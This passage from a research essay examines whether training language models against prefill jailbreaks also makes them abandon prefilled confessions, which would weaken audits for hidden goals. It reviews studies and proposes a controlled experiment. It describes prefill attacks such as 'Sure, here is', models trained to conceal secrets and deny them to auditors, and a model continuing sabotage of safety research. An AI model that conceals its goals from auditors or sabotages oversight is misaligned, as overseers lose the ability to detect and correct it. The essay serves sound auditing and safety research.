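The second is formatting. When the testing software reloaded saved conversations, it added tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. The software's transcript viewer did not show the tags, but the tested model received them, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering. Removing the tags changed how Claude Opus 4.5 attributed chats by 24 percentage points. On the software problems, the change was about 9 points in the opposite direction, which could be chance with only 47 transcripts in each group. On other harmless agent tasks, the change was under 3 points.

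In a final test, 14 models received the same 198 conversations, with one assistant message either left alone or replaced. Each model rated how likely it was that someone had replaced the message, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced and one original message, it would give the replaced one the higher rating about 80% of the time. But the tested models had not written the original messages either, so the test measures how well a model spots a message that doesn't fit the others, not how well it recognises its own writing.

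When the researchers only had the models continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model failed to detect the insertion just because its replies don't mention it.

### Accepting a word that fits the model's internal state

Style can't be the only clue, because models also disown single prefilled words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as the reply. When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word or it was an accident, the models usually called it an accident.

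A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out again what it would have answered, or by drawing on the answer it had prepared internally before the forced word appeared. To test the second possibility, Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept such as bread and added it while the model processed the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the forced word as intentional more often and made up reasons why it had come to mind.

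Lindsey tried the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, so the disturbance alone can't explain the result. Adding the right pattern after the forced word didn't make the model more likely to accept it, which suggests its judgment depends on its state before the word appeared. The two explanations are still hard to separate completely, because a model that rereads a sentence whose internal representation now includes bread might also conclude that "bread" was a natural answer.

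The experiment raises the possibility that a model would accept a true prefilled confession more readily than a false one, but it tested a forced word, which is very different from a confession. The effect was also strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. Even Opus 4.1 has limited access to its internal state. In a related test, Lindsey told the model that a concept might be added to its internal activity and asked whether it detected one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the added concept in only about 20% of trials, though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing added.

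Lindsey attributes Claude's skill at spotting out-of-character text, the behaviour that worries auditors, to training against prefill jailbreaks. However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of this training. Macar, Yang and colleagues provide some indirect support in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found that models detect added concepts best when writing as the assistant they became in post-training, and concluded that the ability comes largely from post-training. But post-training covers far more than jailbreak resistance, and noticing an added concept is a different task from noticing inserted text.

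### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's tests of it, notes that prefilled replies had been a significant route for misuse of earlier models. The public API no longer accepts them, so outsiders can't repeat Wang and colleagues' tests of unfinished answers on newer Claude models. Outsiders can still test complete assistant messages inserted earlier in the conversation. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 slightly less vulnerable to such insertions than Opus 4.5.

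Anthropic let the AI agent that audited Opus 4.6 use prefilling, saying that prefills have some modest additional value in getting the model to describe itself. It also told the agent to use complete inserted messages more often than in past audits, and unfinished ones less often. Anthropic's judgement is much weaker evidence of prefilling's value than a measured disclosure rate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to selected partners, includes a test by outside evaluators. They gave the model transcripts in which an AI research agent had already taken small steps to undermine safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its actions didn't match its written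 reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% and 8% for the two older models.

The evaluators caution that a model would meet such a situation in real use only if it had started the sabotage itself. Anthropic calls the weakness fairly narrow and reports that Mythos Preview had improved against prefills meant to elicit help with conventional misuse, such as weapons. A newer model can therefore resist one kind of inserted text better than its predecessor and another kind worse. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show whether training against harmful prefixes contributed to either change.

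## Whether jailbreak training also makes models abandon prefilled confessions

Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so it often fails once someone supplies a harmful opening. Concealment training could have the same weakness, because a model's denials may also depend on how its reply begins.

The results of Cywiński and colleagues are consistent with this for two of their three planted secrets, which the models withheld when asked but usually revealed after a prefill. Kwon's finding that a prefill works mostly through ordinary text continuation may explain why prefilling overcomes both refusals and denials. The effect on refusals holds across several wordings and beyond very small models. Six different affirmative openings lowered the refusal rate from 100% to between 0% and 37%, and "Sure, here is" lowered the refusal rate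 of Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, from 100% to 15%.

If refusal and concealment are vulnerable to prefilling for the same reason, training a model to resist prefilled jailbreaks may also make it better at concealment. A developer who teaches a model to go back to refusing after "Sure, here is" may also teach it to go back to denying that it has a secret after "My secret is". The developer's jailbreak tests would show the improvement in refusal but not the change in concealment.

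This argument assumes that concealment is shallow, meaning that the model would state its secret once it was past the opening. That isn't true of every model. The Taboo model usually names a wrong word after a prefilled confession, and 29% of the prefilled replies that Casademunt and colleagues got from Qwen3-32B still contained a falsehood. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to keep a secret after a prefill. Prefilling already works poorly on such models, so recovery training can do less damage to audits of them.

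The argument also assumes that recovery training generalizes to text that isn't harmful. Whether it does depends on the rule a model infers from its training examples.

### Three rules that fit the same examples

A recovery example contains a harmful request, a reply that begins to comply, and then a switch to refusal. At least three rules would produce that switch. Under a harm rule, the model abandons a prefix when continuing would cause harm. Under a usual-answer rule, it returns to the answer it would normally have given. Under an authorship rule, it rejects text that it did not write.

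The table shows what each rule predicts for a model that normally denies having a secret. The last column covers an opinion the model doesn't hold on a harmless subject, such as video games.

| Rule | Harmful prefix | True confession | False confession | Harmless opinion from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Leaves | Continues, unless the secret sounds harmful | Continues, unless the secret sounds harmful | Continues |
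| Usual answer | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Authorship | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

The harm rule is the only one under which a model continues true confessions. The model continues false ones too, so an auditor would be no better at telling them apart than before. An auditor would like a model that abandons a confession only when it is false, and none of these rules produces that.

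The usual-answer and authorship rules predict the same behavior here, but their predictions would differ for a model that admits its secret freely, as Anthropic's planted-secret model did before concealment training. Confessing is that model's usual answer, so under the usual-answer rule it could continue a true confession prefilled by an auditor. Under the authorship rule, it would still disown the auditor's words.

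Recovery data doesn't distinguish between these rules. In recovery examples with a prefix, the exchange is harmful and the reply departs from what the model would have written. Neither is true of the everyday instructions that Qi and colleagues mixed in. The data has no harmless replies that depart from what the model would have written, and most confessions are replies of this kind.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this gap matters. Suppose a simple classifier determines whether the model abandons a prefix. Its score starts at −5, with one weight added if the exchange is harmful and another if the reply departs from the usual answer. The logistic function converts the total into a probability of abandoning the prefix. A total of 5 gives 99.3%, 0 gives 50% and −5 gives 0.7%.

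| Weight on harm | Weight on departure | Leaves a harmful prefix | Leaves an ordinary reply | Leaves a harmless confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

All three classifiers fit the training data equally well, but they treat confessions very differently. A classifier that began with both weights at zero would raise them together, because the two properties always occur together in its data, and would end up close to the middle row. A language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal about harm before this training, which may make the harm rule easier to learn, but it has also learned what it usually says.

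The choice of prefixes could affect which rule a model learns. Qi and colleagues supplied up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. *INSEP* (2026), a method meant to stop people from removing an open-weight model's ability to refuse, instead pairs each harmful request with one of 86 agreeable openings and draws a new one at every training step. An opening like "Certainly, here is" contains nothing harmful, so the model has to look at the request to learn the harm rule. It could also learn to start again whenever it sees an eager opening to a request it would refuse.

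Some newer training should worry auditors because it trains models to abandon prefilled text even when nothing harmful is involved. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* includes harmless requests paired with overcautious reasoning, where the right response is to abandon that reasoning.

### How far harm explains what models do

Models have the information they would need to follow the harm rule. Kwon weakened the prefill until a model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, then checked whether the model's internal rating of each request's harmfulness predicted which ones it refused. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher rating 63% to 72% of the time, depending on which layer the rating came from. The length of the request and the number of alarming words in it predicted almost nothing. So even without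 recovery training, a model's tendency to abandon a prefill depends partly on how harmful it rates the request. The evidence is moderate at best, because it comes from only 70 requests.

Kwon also varied harm and alarming wording separately. Refusal depended mostly on harm, but alarming wording caused some refusals of harmless requests. A model with a crude idea of harm might similarly treat a confession such as "My secret is that I sabotage safety research" like a dangerous instruction, even though it describes something harmful without helping anyone do it.

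The auditor's prefill would normally stop at "My secret is", which isn't alarming, so anything alarming would come in the model's own continuation. Recovery training teaches a model to break off well into a reply. Under the harm rule, the model might therefore admit to adding chocolate to recipes but stop before admitting to sabotage. Prefilled confessions could then fail for the secrets an auditor most needs to find.

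A defence that Yang and colleagues built shows another way in which a harm rule can spread to secrets. J-Anchor doesn't retrain the model. It reads the model's internal signals for harm and refusal at the assistant marker, before the prefill, and later restores the refusal signal if the prefill has weakened it. To leave harmless requests alone, it acts only if this score is above a threshold:

g = average over selected layers of max(refusal signal, harm signal)

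Each signal is measured in standard deviations above its average for harmless prompts. The score is the larger of the two signals, so a request can score highly without a high harm signal. Suppose a question about a secret has a harm signal of 0.2 and a refusal signal of 3, because concealment training has taught the model to decline it. If the threshold is below the resulting score of 3, J-Anchor will push the model back towards declining after the prefill "My secret is". Yang and colleagues tested harmful requests, harmless requests and mathematics problems, but no confessions, so it is unknown whether this happens in practice.

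Harm can't fully explain how current models behave, though. Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes abandon harmless inserted opinions about video games and folders.

### The pull of the usual answer

Resistance followed the model's usual preference in all eight of Wang and colleagues' models, which is the best evidence for the usual-answer rule. A model with a well-practised denial also has a usual answer, so the rule suggests it may return to that denial after a prefilled confession.

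The pull is far from absolute. When an opposing opinion was prefilled at the start of the answer, where an auditor would put a confession, Claude Opus 4.5 followed it about four times in five. The rate for confessions could also be quite different, because a preference for blockbuster games is a much weaker habit than a denial that a model has practised on thousands of interrogations.

Nobody has shown that recovery training causes models to return to their usual answers after a prefill. Wang and colleagues compared eight finished models rather than the same model before and after such training. The eight included DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder, whose developers have released other open-weight models that Struppek and colleagues could still jailbreak with prefills. A model may therefore return to its usual answer without effective training against harmful prefixes, perhaps simply because it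 has a stable preference.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes a defence that trains models towards the usual answer directly. The original model first reads a harmful request without a prefill, and the software records its probabilities for the first token of the reply. The model in training then reads the same request with a prefill. The main part of the loss compares its predictions at each position along the prefill with the recorded ones:

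L = average over positions t of KL(p_usual, q_t) + 0.1 × L_refusal

Here p_usual is the recorded distribution, q_t is the trained model's prediction at position t, and L_refusal is a small term from ordinary examples of refusals. In effect, the model is trained to start its usual reply at any position in the prefill.

The researchers tested the trained models on 50 new harmful requests with prefills. Before training, the prefill raised compliance by 52 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 36 on Gemma-3-27B. After training, the prefill made no difference on either model. With 50 requests, the test could have missed a remaining effect of a few points.

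The main part of this loss isn't specific to harmful requests. If a developer applied it to a question about a secret, the recorded distribution would be for the start of a denial, and the model would learn to deny after every word of a prefilled confession. The developer has no reason to include such questions, so the issue is whether a model trained only on harmful requests would also abandon prefilled confessions.

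In another experiment in the same paper, training a model not to take on a harmful identity also stopped it from taking on harmless ones. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters received up to 32 biographical facts about a person, each innocent in itself, and answered questions such as "What is your name?" With 32 facts, the untrained model took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time and of harmless ones, such as Marie Curie, 97% of the time. It was then trained on 200 examples about Hitler to answer as it would have without the facts. The trained model didn't take on any of the 44 identities, 20 of which were harmless. Training on Gandhi instead gave the same result. The model seems to have learned to ignore biographical context in general.

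This is only an indirect warning about confessions, because the facts were in the prompt and not in the assistant's turn. Each fact also looked innocent, so the model was less likely to link what it learned to harm than if it had been trained on the openings of dangerous answers. The 19 questions in the training pool included the four test questions, so the model may have partly memorised good answers to them. The result also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to keep its attention patterns the same, instead of its output, it still adopted about half of the identities, harmful and harmless alike.

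Returning to the usual answer helps only if that answer is good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave each of 108 models one of four deliberate faults, then trained them for consistency in seven ways. One of these was a version of the method that *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* uses against prefills. The training generally reduced the habit of exploiting flawed scoring, but it usually made models more inclined to agree with users' wrong answers. That second fault shrank in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

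Africa and Mani argue that pressure to be consistent should remove brittle faults and may strengthen stable ones. None of their models had a secret to conceal, but a trained denial is a very stable behaviour. After concealment training, Anthropic's planted-secret model disclosed its objective in only 3% of interrogations. If a developer used that model's unprefilled replies as training targets, about 97% of them would conceal the objective.

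### Little sign of an authorship rule

Resistance hardly changed when Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text, although an authorship rule predicts that models will resist text more when it looks less like their own. Across models, rephrasing multiplied the odds of resisting by about 0.96, and the range of plausible values included no change. For Gemini 3 Flash, rephrasing the start of the answer lowered resistance by 21 percentage points.

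The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is less certain. Wang and colleagues found that rephrasing had almost no effect on its resistance in one analysis but multiplied the odds of resistance by about 1.6 in another. They prefer the first because it accounts for resistance being easier on some questions than others. In both analyses, text that opposed the model's preference had a far larger effect.

That larger effect doesn't rule out an authorship rule. A model that disowned the inserted text and answered afresh would also arrive at its usual answer, and if the text had supported that answer, the model would appear to have followed it. The evidence against the rule comes from the rephrasing results, which show only that models don't use style to decide whether to resist. Wang and colleagues say that without looking inside the models, it is hard to tell whether resistance comes from recognising foreign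 text or from habit.

### Why there may be no conflict

Qi and colleagues and *INSEP* train models only against prefixes that follow harmful requests. A model can easily tell a question like "What is your secret?" from a request for help with a burglary. The everyday instructions in the training mix also train it to keep answering harmless questions as it did before.

How well recovery training generalizes is hard to predict, even among harmful requests. Qi and colleagues' training helped against an attack that uses no prefill and instead varies the token-sampling settings until the model gives a harmful answer. On one set of requests, the attack's success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. But when Yuan and colleagues trained a model on harmful prefixes alone, an attack that hid the request in a programming task worked as well as before. If the training doesn't always carry over to harmful requests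 in another format, it may well not make models abandon prefilled confessions.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also tests whether training against one problem helps with another, but its results for prefills are hard to use because two of its tables disagree. After Gemma was trained against flattery, a prefill raised its compliance by 34 points. The increase without that training was 52 points in one table, which would make the improvement large, and 36 in another, which would make it almost zero. All of these tests measure how other training affects prefill attacks, and none measures how training against prefills changes a model's other behavior.

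Models may not separate harmful requests from secrets as cleanly as their training data does. Casademunt and colleagues note that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions much as they refuse harmful ones. They expected that removing the internal signal for refusing harmful requests would largely lift censorship on questions the models always refuse. If they are right, training that strengthens this signal against harmful prefixes could also strengthen political refusals, and perhaps refusals to discuss a secret. Their main tests don't settle this, because they chose questions that the models sometimes answered.

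Unlike a harmful prefix, a true confession may also match what the model already represents internally. If prefilled confessions work like the forced words in Lindsey's experiment, a model might continue a true one and reject a false one, which is what an auditor wants.

This would help only if the secret is active in the model when the auditor asks about it. The secret often seems to be active in the User Gender model, since readings of the model's internal state usually revealed the gender while it was declining to say. Readings of the Taboo model rarely led to the right word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can decline a direct question without activating the secret at all. A prefilled confession would then match nothing active in the model, and the model might well go back to its denial.

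### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have trained a model only against harmful prefixes and then tested it on prefilled confessions. Published studies also don't appear to have measured how such training affects a model's honesty or its willingness to continue a harmless prefill.

The usual checks for side effects would probably miss the problem. Qi and colleagues compared answers to ordinary instructions before and after recovery training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a general knowledge test went from 59.4% to 58.6%. Neither test prefills the model's reply, so a model that had learned to abandon every unfamiliar opening would do as well on both as one that had learned to abandon only harmful ones.

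## Testing one model for both properties and reading the result

A direct test needs four versions of one model that differ only in whether they have a planted secret and whether they have gone through recovery training.

| | Without recovery training | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| No secret | Plain version | Recovery version |
| Planted secret | Secret version | Combined version |

The main comparison is between the secret version and the combined version. If the combined version reveals its secret less often after the same prefills, recovery training has made prefilled confessions less useful. The plain and recovery versions have no secret, so they show how often those prefills produce false confessions.

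### Building the four versions

The starting model should follow prefills readily and rarely confess to things it doesn't do. Llama 3.3 70B, the model used for the main AuditBench results, is a poor choice on the second criterion. Cooney and colleagues asked the original model, with no planted behaviour, 40 questions about each of four AuditBench behaviours, such as inventing citations. It falsely admitted to each behaviour in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. It also said that it had a hidden objective but, when asked separately, that it had no secret objective. None of these questions came with a prefill. With so many false admissions at the start, a change in the false disclosure rate would be hard to detect.

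The secret should be one that experimenters can verify without asking about it, and the user's gender works well. Cooney and colleagues built their own versions of the User Gender model and gave them tasks unlike those in training, such as translating into French a sentence whose verb endings depend on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The version based on Qwen 3.6 27B applied the planted gender in 78% of such tasks. The original female version, from Cywiński and colleagues, assumed the user was male in 23% of them.

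A second set of four versions should have a secret that sounds harmful, in case recovery training affects such secrets more. One suitable choice is Cooney and colleagues' model that deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English.

Concealment training should cover only direct questions. If it also covered prefilled confessions, the versions with a secret would already resist them before recovery training began. The versions without a secret need matching training, which can use the same questions about health and diet, with answers that would suit anyone, and the same replies in which the assistant says it can't tell the user's gender. All four versions then deny knowing the user's gender, and the denial is false in the two that have a secret.

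Recovery training also needs a matched control. If experimenters follow the recipe of Qi and colleagues, they should train the versions without recovery training on the same harmful requests, refusals and everyday instructions, but with no prefixes. Otherwise the extra training on refusals could explain a difference between the versions.

Experimenters should train the secret into the model before giving it recovery training, because Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can weaken recovery training. Recovery training might in turn weaken the secret, so experimenters should repeat the French test at the end. If the model no longer used the planted gender in that test, a low disclosure rate would mean only that it had lost the secret.

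### Four rates and how to score them

The experiment measures four things:

- the attack success rate on new harmful requests, with and without a harmful prefix;
- the disclosure rate of the two versions that have the secret;
- the false disclosure rate of the two versions that don't;
- the share of harmless prefills that each version abandons.

Wang and colleagues' test items on everyday preferences can be reused to measure how often a model follows harmless prefills. The researchers had another model guess, from the unfinished text alone, which option each prefill favoured, and dropped the items it got wrong. Without that check, a low rate of following prefills could just mean that the prefills were vague.

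*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) illustrates how easily false disclosures can be mistaken for real ones. The researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the replies. One version, for example, leaves out obvious safety warnings in that case. Each version had a control that behaves well in every context. For each behaviour, the researchers drew 100 continuations from each of five prefills and five plain-text passages. The models with planted behaviours "leaked" at rates indistinguishable from those of their controls.

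The test's design made leaks from the control models likely. In one case the user complains that the model ignores risks, and the prefill agrees that it does and stops at "The reason is that". A continuation counted as a leak if it acknowledged the behaviour, described it recognisably or gave a plausible cause for it. A control model without the planted behaviour can meet the last condition by finishing the sentence. Less leading prefills might still work, but the result shows that a high disclosure rate can be misleading. Anyone who had tested only the planted-behaviour models might have taken the leaks for real disclosures.

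The stricter AuditBench rule (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues) counts only the planted behaviour, which suits the disclosure rate. For false disclosures, the scorer also has to count invented secrets, because an auditor who doesn't know the truth would take those for confessions too.

The prefills must allow continuations that disclose no secret. A prefill that ends just before "male" or "female" would elicit a gender from all four versions. "My secret is" is better, though it still presupposes a secret. An opening such as "Looking at how I answer you," presupposes less.

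A yes-or-no score also doesn't record what a model does instead of confessing. Casademunt and colleagues asked models whether their last answer had been inaccurate, and sorted the replies into confessions, replies that stood by the answer, and others, such as refusals to judge it. For prefills, five outcomes are worth separating: the model names the true secret, names a different one, denies having any, breaks off without answering, or carries on without naming anything. A second judge should score a sample of the replies. Wang and colleagues' two judge models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

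### Which pattern would support which rule

Every row of the table except the last gives the change that the harm, usual-answer and authorship rules each predict from recovery training. The last row covers only the trained versions.

| Measure | Harm | Usual answer | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Disclosure of a harmless secret | No change | Falls | Falls |
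| Disclosure of a harmful-sounding secret | May fall | Falls | Falls |
| Abandoned harmless opinions that oppose the usual choice | No change | Rise | Rise |
| Effect of rewriting a prefill in the model's own style | None | None | Model abandons it less often |

Developers already measure attack success, but it is the only row that doesn't distinguish between the rules. The last row distinguishes the usual-answer rule from the authorship rule. Experimenters test it by keeping the content of each prefill fixed and changing only the style.

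None of the rules covers the case where recovery training lowers disclosure of the harmless secret but the model still follows harmless opinions. That result would suggest that the model treats questions about secrets much as it treats harmful requests, perhaps because it learned to decline both.

The best outcome for both auditors and developers is that attack success falls and nothing else changes. Real results will probably be less clear-cut. Disclosure might fall from 90% to 70%, for example, so the experiment has to be large enough to detect a change of that size.

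### How many trials

For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent trials needed per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For 90% and 70%:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 59

So about 60 trials per version are enough. The Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion, illustrates this. With 60 trials, the interval is 80% to 95% for an observed 90%, and 57% to 80% for an observed 70%. With 20 trials, the intervals are 70% to 97% and 48% to 85%, which overlap heavily.

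Comparing false disclosure rates takes many more trials because both rates are small. By the same formula, distinguishing 5% from 2% takes about 585 trials per version. Wang and colleagues required at least 327 usable questions per model for their own measurements, and only eight of 22 models had that many.

These figures assume independent trials, and repeated samples from one prompt are not independent. If the model confesses once after a given question and opening, it will probably do so again. A common correction is

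effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike those samples are. Suppose experimenters draw ten samples from each of 20 prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The 200 replies are then worth 200 / 5.5, or about 36 independent trials, too few to separate 90% from 70%. Sixty different prompts with one sample each would be cheaper and better.

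Even a thousand prompts can show only that these particular models differ. Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, so one secret version and one combined version might differ by chance. To attribute the difference to recovery training, experimenters have to train all four versions several times, with different random seeds and different secrets. Kane and colleagues averaged five training runs for each model in their AuditBench comparison.

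### Several phrases and several lengths

Near-identical openings had very different success rates on Cywiński and colleagues' User Gender model, so a test with one opening could give almost any result. Choosing the opening that works best on the secret version also biases the comparison, because part of its success there will be luck that won't carry over to the combined version. Disclosure will then seem to fall even if recovery training did nothing. It is safer to fix a set of openings in advance, use them all on every version, and report the spread along with the average.

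Prefix length matters more for some models than for others. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested harmful prefixes of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens, and Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers at a similarly high rate at every length. Recovery-trained models, by contrast, can resist short prefixes well but still fail against much longer ones.

The prefill "My secret is" has only a few tokens. Comparing it with a 500-token harmful answer would be unfair, because the model could abandon the confession and continue the harmful answer just because of their lengths. The test should use the same lengths for both kinds of prefix, for example 5, 25 and 100 tokens.

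Text added to lengthen a confession should be neutral, such as a few sentences about wanting to answer carefully, so that it doesn't supply the confession's content. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a light prefill such as "The answer is" arguably doesn't change a model's beliefs, while one that contains part of the answer may.

### From rates to probabilities

An auditor examining a real model doesn't know whether it has a secret. The rates from models with planted secrets help the auditor decide how much to believe the real model's output. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

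Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Tests on similar models gave a disclosure rate of 90% and a false disclosure rate of 5%. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden goal and 900 would not:

| | Confess | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a hidden goal | 90 | 10 |
| 900 without one | 45 | 855 |

A model counts as silent if it does not confess, even if it denies having a hidden goal. Of the 865 silent models, 10 have a hidden goal, so silence lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 1.2%. Of the 135 models that confess, 90 have one, so a confession raises the probability to about 67%.

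Now suppose that recovery training cuts the disclosure rate to 10% and the false disclosure rate to 2%:

| | Confess | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a hidden goal | 10 | 90 |
| 900 without one | 18 | 882 |

Silence now leaves the probability at 90/972, or about 9.3%, almost where it started. A confession raises it to 10/28, or about 36%.

With p for the starting probability, d for the disclosure rate and f for the false disclosure rate, the general formulas are

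P(goal | confession) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

P(goal | silence) = p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

The strength of a confession depends on the ratio of d to f, which falls from 18 to 5 in this example. But if recovery training cut false disclosures to 0.1% while leaving true ones at 10%, the ratio would be 100, and a confession would raise the probability that the model has the goal to about 92%. If models with and without the goal confess equally often, as Kane and colleagues' models and controls did, a confession leaves the probability at 10%.

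Often the auditor won't know which pair of rates applies. If there is an even chance that recovery training has had the effect shown in the second table, the average rates are 50% and 3.5%, and silence lowers the probability only to about 5.4%.

Asking again helps less than it seems to. With the second pair of rates, if the model stays silent 50 times and the attempts are independent, each silence multiplies the odds that it has a goal by 0.90/0.98, and the probability falls to about 0.2%. But each model may instead respond the same way every time, so that 10% of models with a goal always confess and the rest never do, while 2% of models without one always confess and the rest never do. In that case, silences after the first add no evidence, and the probability stays at 9.3%. A real model will be somewhere between these two cases. Repeated confessions have the same weakness, because a false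 answer can come up in nearly every run, as decoys did.

Cooney and colleagues sketch how test results could support a strong claim, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has the goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The claim would depend on how often a detector misses a lie. For prefilled confessions, the miss rate is one minus the disclosure rate. Suppose the starting probability that the model holds this belief is 10%, and models without it falsely confess 5% of the time. If the model does not confess, the probability would fall below 5% as long as the disclosure rate is above 55%, which is not a demanding threshold.

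It is hard to show that the rate carries over from models with planted secrets to the model under audit. Experimenters have to prove that their models hold the secret, so they can only use secrets that some method can detect, and those may be easier to detect in general. A capable model may also recognise the test and behave differently in it. A developer's training may push a model towards concealment more strongly than experimenters can reproduce. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support such high-confidence claims. They didn't study prefilled confessions as a detector, but a claim based on such confessions would need the same assumptions.

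### What an auditor can conclude

If a prefill-resistant model doesn't disclose an objective, that is only weak evidence that it has none, since a model can stop disclosing an objective and still pursue it, as in the replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues.

An auditor can get some idea of a model's resistance by prefilling harmless opinions that it doesn't normally express. If the model abandons many of them, the auditor should give little weight to its failure to reveal anything under prefilling. If it continues nearly all of them, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may return to a denial it was trained to give more readily than to its usual preference for one kind of video game.

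The auditor should treat a confession as a lead and use it to make a falsifiable prediction about the model's behaviour. The auditor should then test that prediction without a prefill or any mention of the confession. If a model confesses to getting English maths questions wrong on purpose, the auditor can set the same problems in English and Spanish and compare the scores.

This is harder when the behaviour appears only under conditions the auditor can't guess. Kane and colleagues' main proposal may help. They fine-tune the model on examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some context tends to pick it up with less training than one that doesn't.

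Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. In a large search, other researchers had found prompts that trigger this behavior, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the trainable parameters, the model's score for fabricated code runs reached 64% of what updating all of them produced, while its scores for anger and recommending hard drugs reached 0%.

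The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, though the researchers had first excluded six others that didn't show their planted behaviour clearly enough. To use it, an auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model and a behaviour to test for, which can come from a confession. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

A model that breaks off from a prefilled confession may be correcting a falsehood or hiding a truth. The break itself doesn't reveal which, especially if the model just tends to return to its usual answer. Other evidence can help:

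| Evidence | Points to a correction | Points to concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on ordinary tasks | Fits the denial | Contradicts the denial |
| Written reasoning | Considers whether the claim is true | States the secret, then decides to deny it |
| Prefilled confessions on neighbouring subjects | Model breaks off from these too | Model breaks off mainly on one subject |
| Later turns | Gives an account that passes checks | Gives an account that fails checks |

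Behaviour is the strongest of these. Cooney and colleagues' gender model denies knowing the user's gender while choosing feminine endings in French. Its reasoning is just as revealing, because there the model states that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. But the researchers trained it to reason openly about its secret, and other models may not do so. Cooney and colleagues also asked the gender models about neighbouring subjects, the user's age and hair colour, which the models didn't know. An auditor can prefill confessions about those as well. A model that breaks off the confession only when the subject is gender deserves a closer look, although training a model heavily to deny one accusation would produce this pattern whether the accusation was true or false.

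A model can also hide something without breaking off its confession. After concealment training like AuditBench's, a smooth, harmless confession doesn't prove that the model is honest.

### Precautions on style, formatting and detection

A model may react to the style of a prefill rather than to the confession it contains. An auditor can reduce this risk by having the tested model write the prefills, as Wang and colleagues did, and can cut them off before they name a secret. The auditor can then rewrite the same prefills in a noticeably different style and rerun the test to see whether style affects the result.

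Plainly true prefills make a useful control. If the model also abandons an opening that correctly says it is an AI, it is reacting to inserted text in general, and its reaction to a prefilled confession does not show whether it is keeping a secret.

Formatting can also reveal an insertion, so the auditor should inspect the exact text the model receives, including any tags the viewing software hides. All comparisons should use the same template, position in the conversation and reasoning setting.

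To measure prefill detection, the auditor can copy the conversation after the model replies and ask in the copy whether the model wrote all of the earlier text. Asking before the reply would warn the model. Some copies should contain only text the model wrote, to show how often it wrongly denies writing it. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately. An auditor needs both because a model might recognise the insertion and give a reassuring answer for the auditor's benefit, or fail to recognise it and return to a denial out of habit.

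### What the developer should disclose

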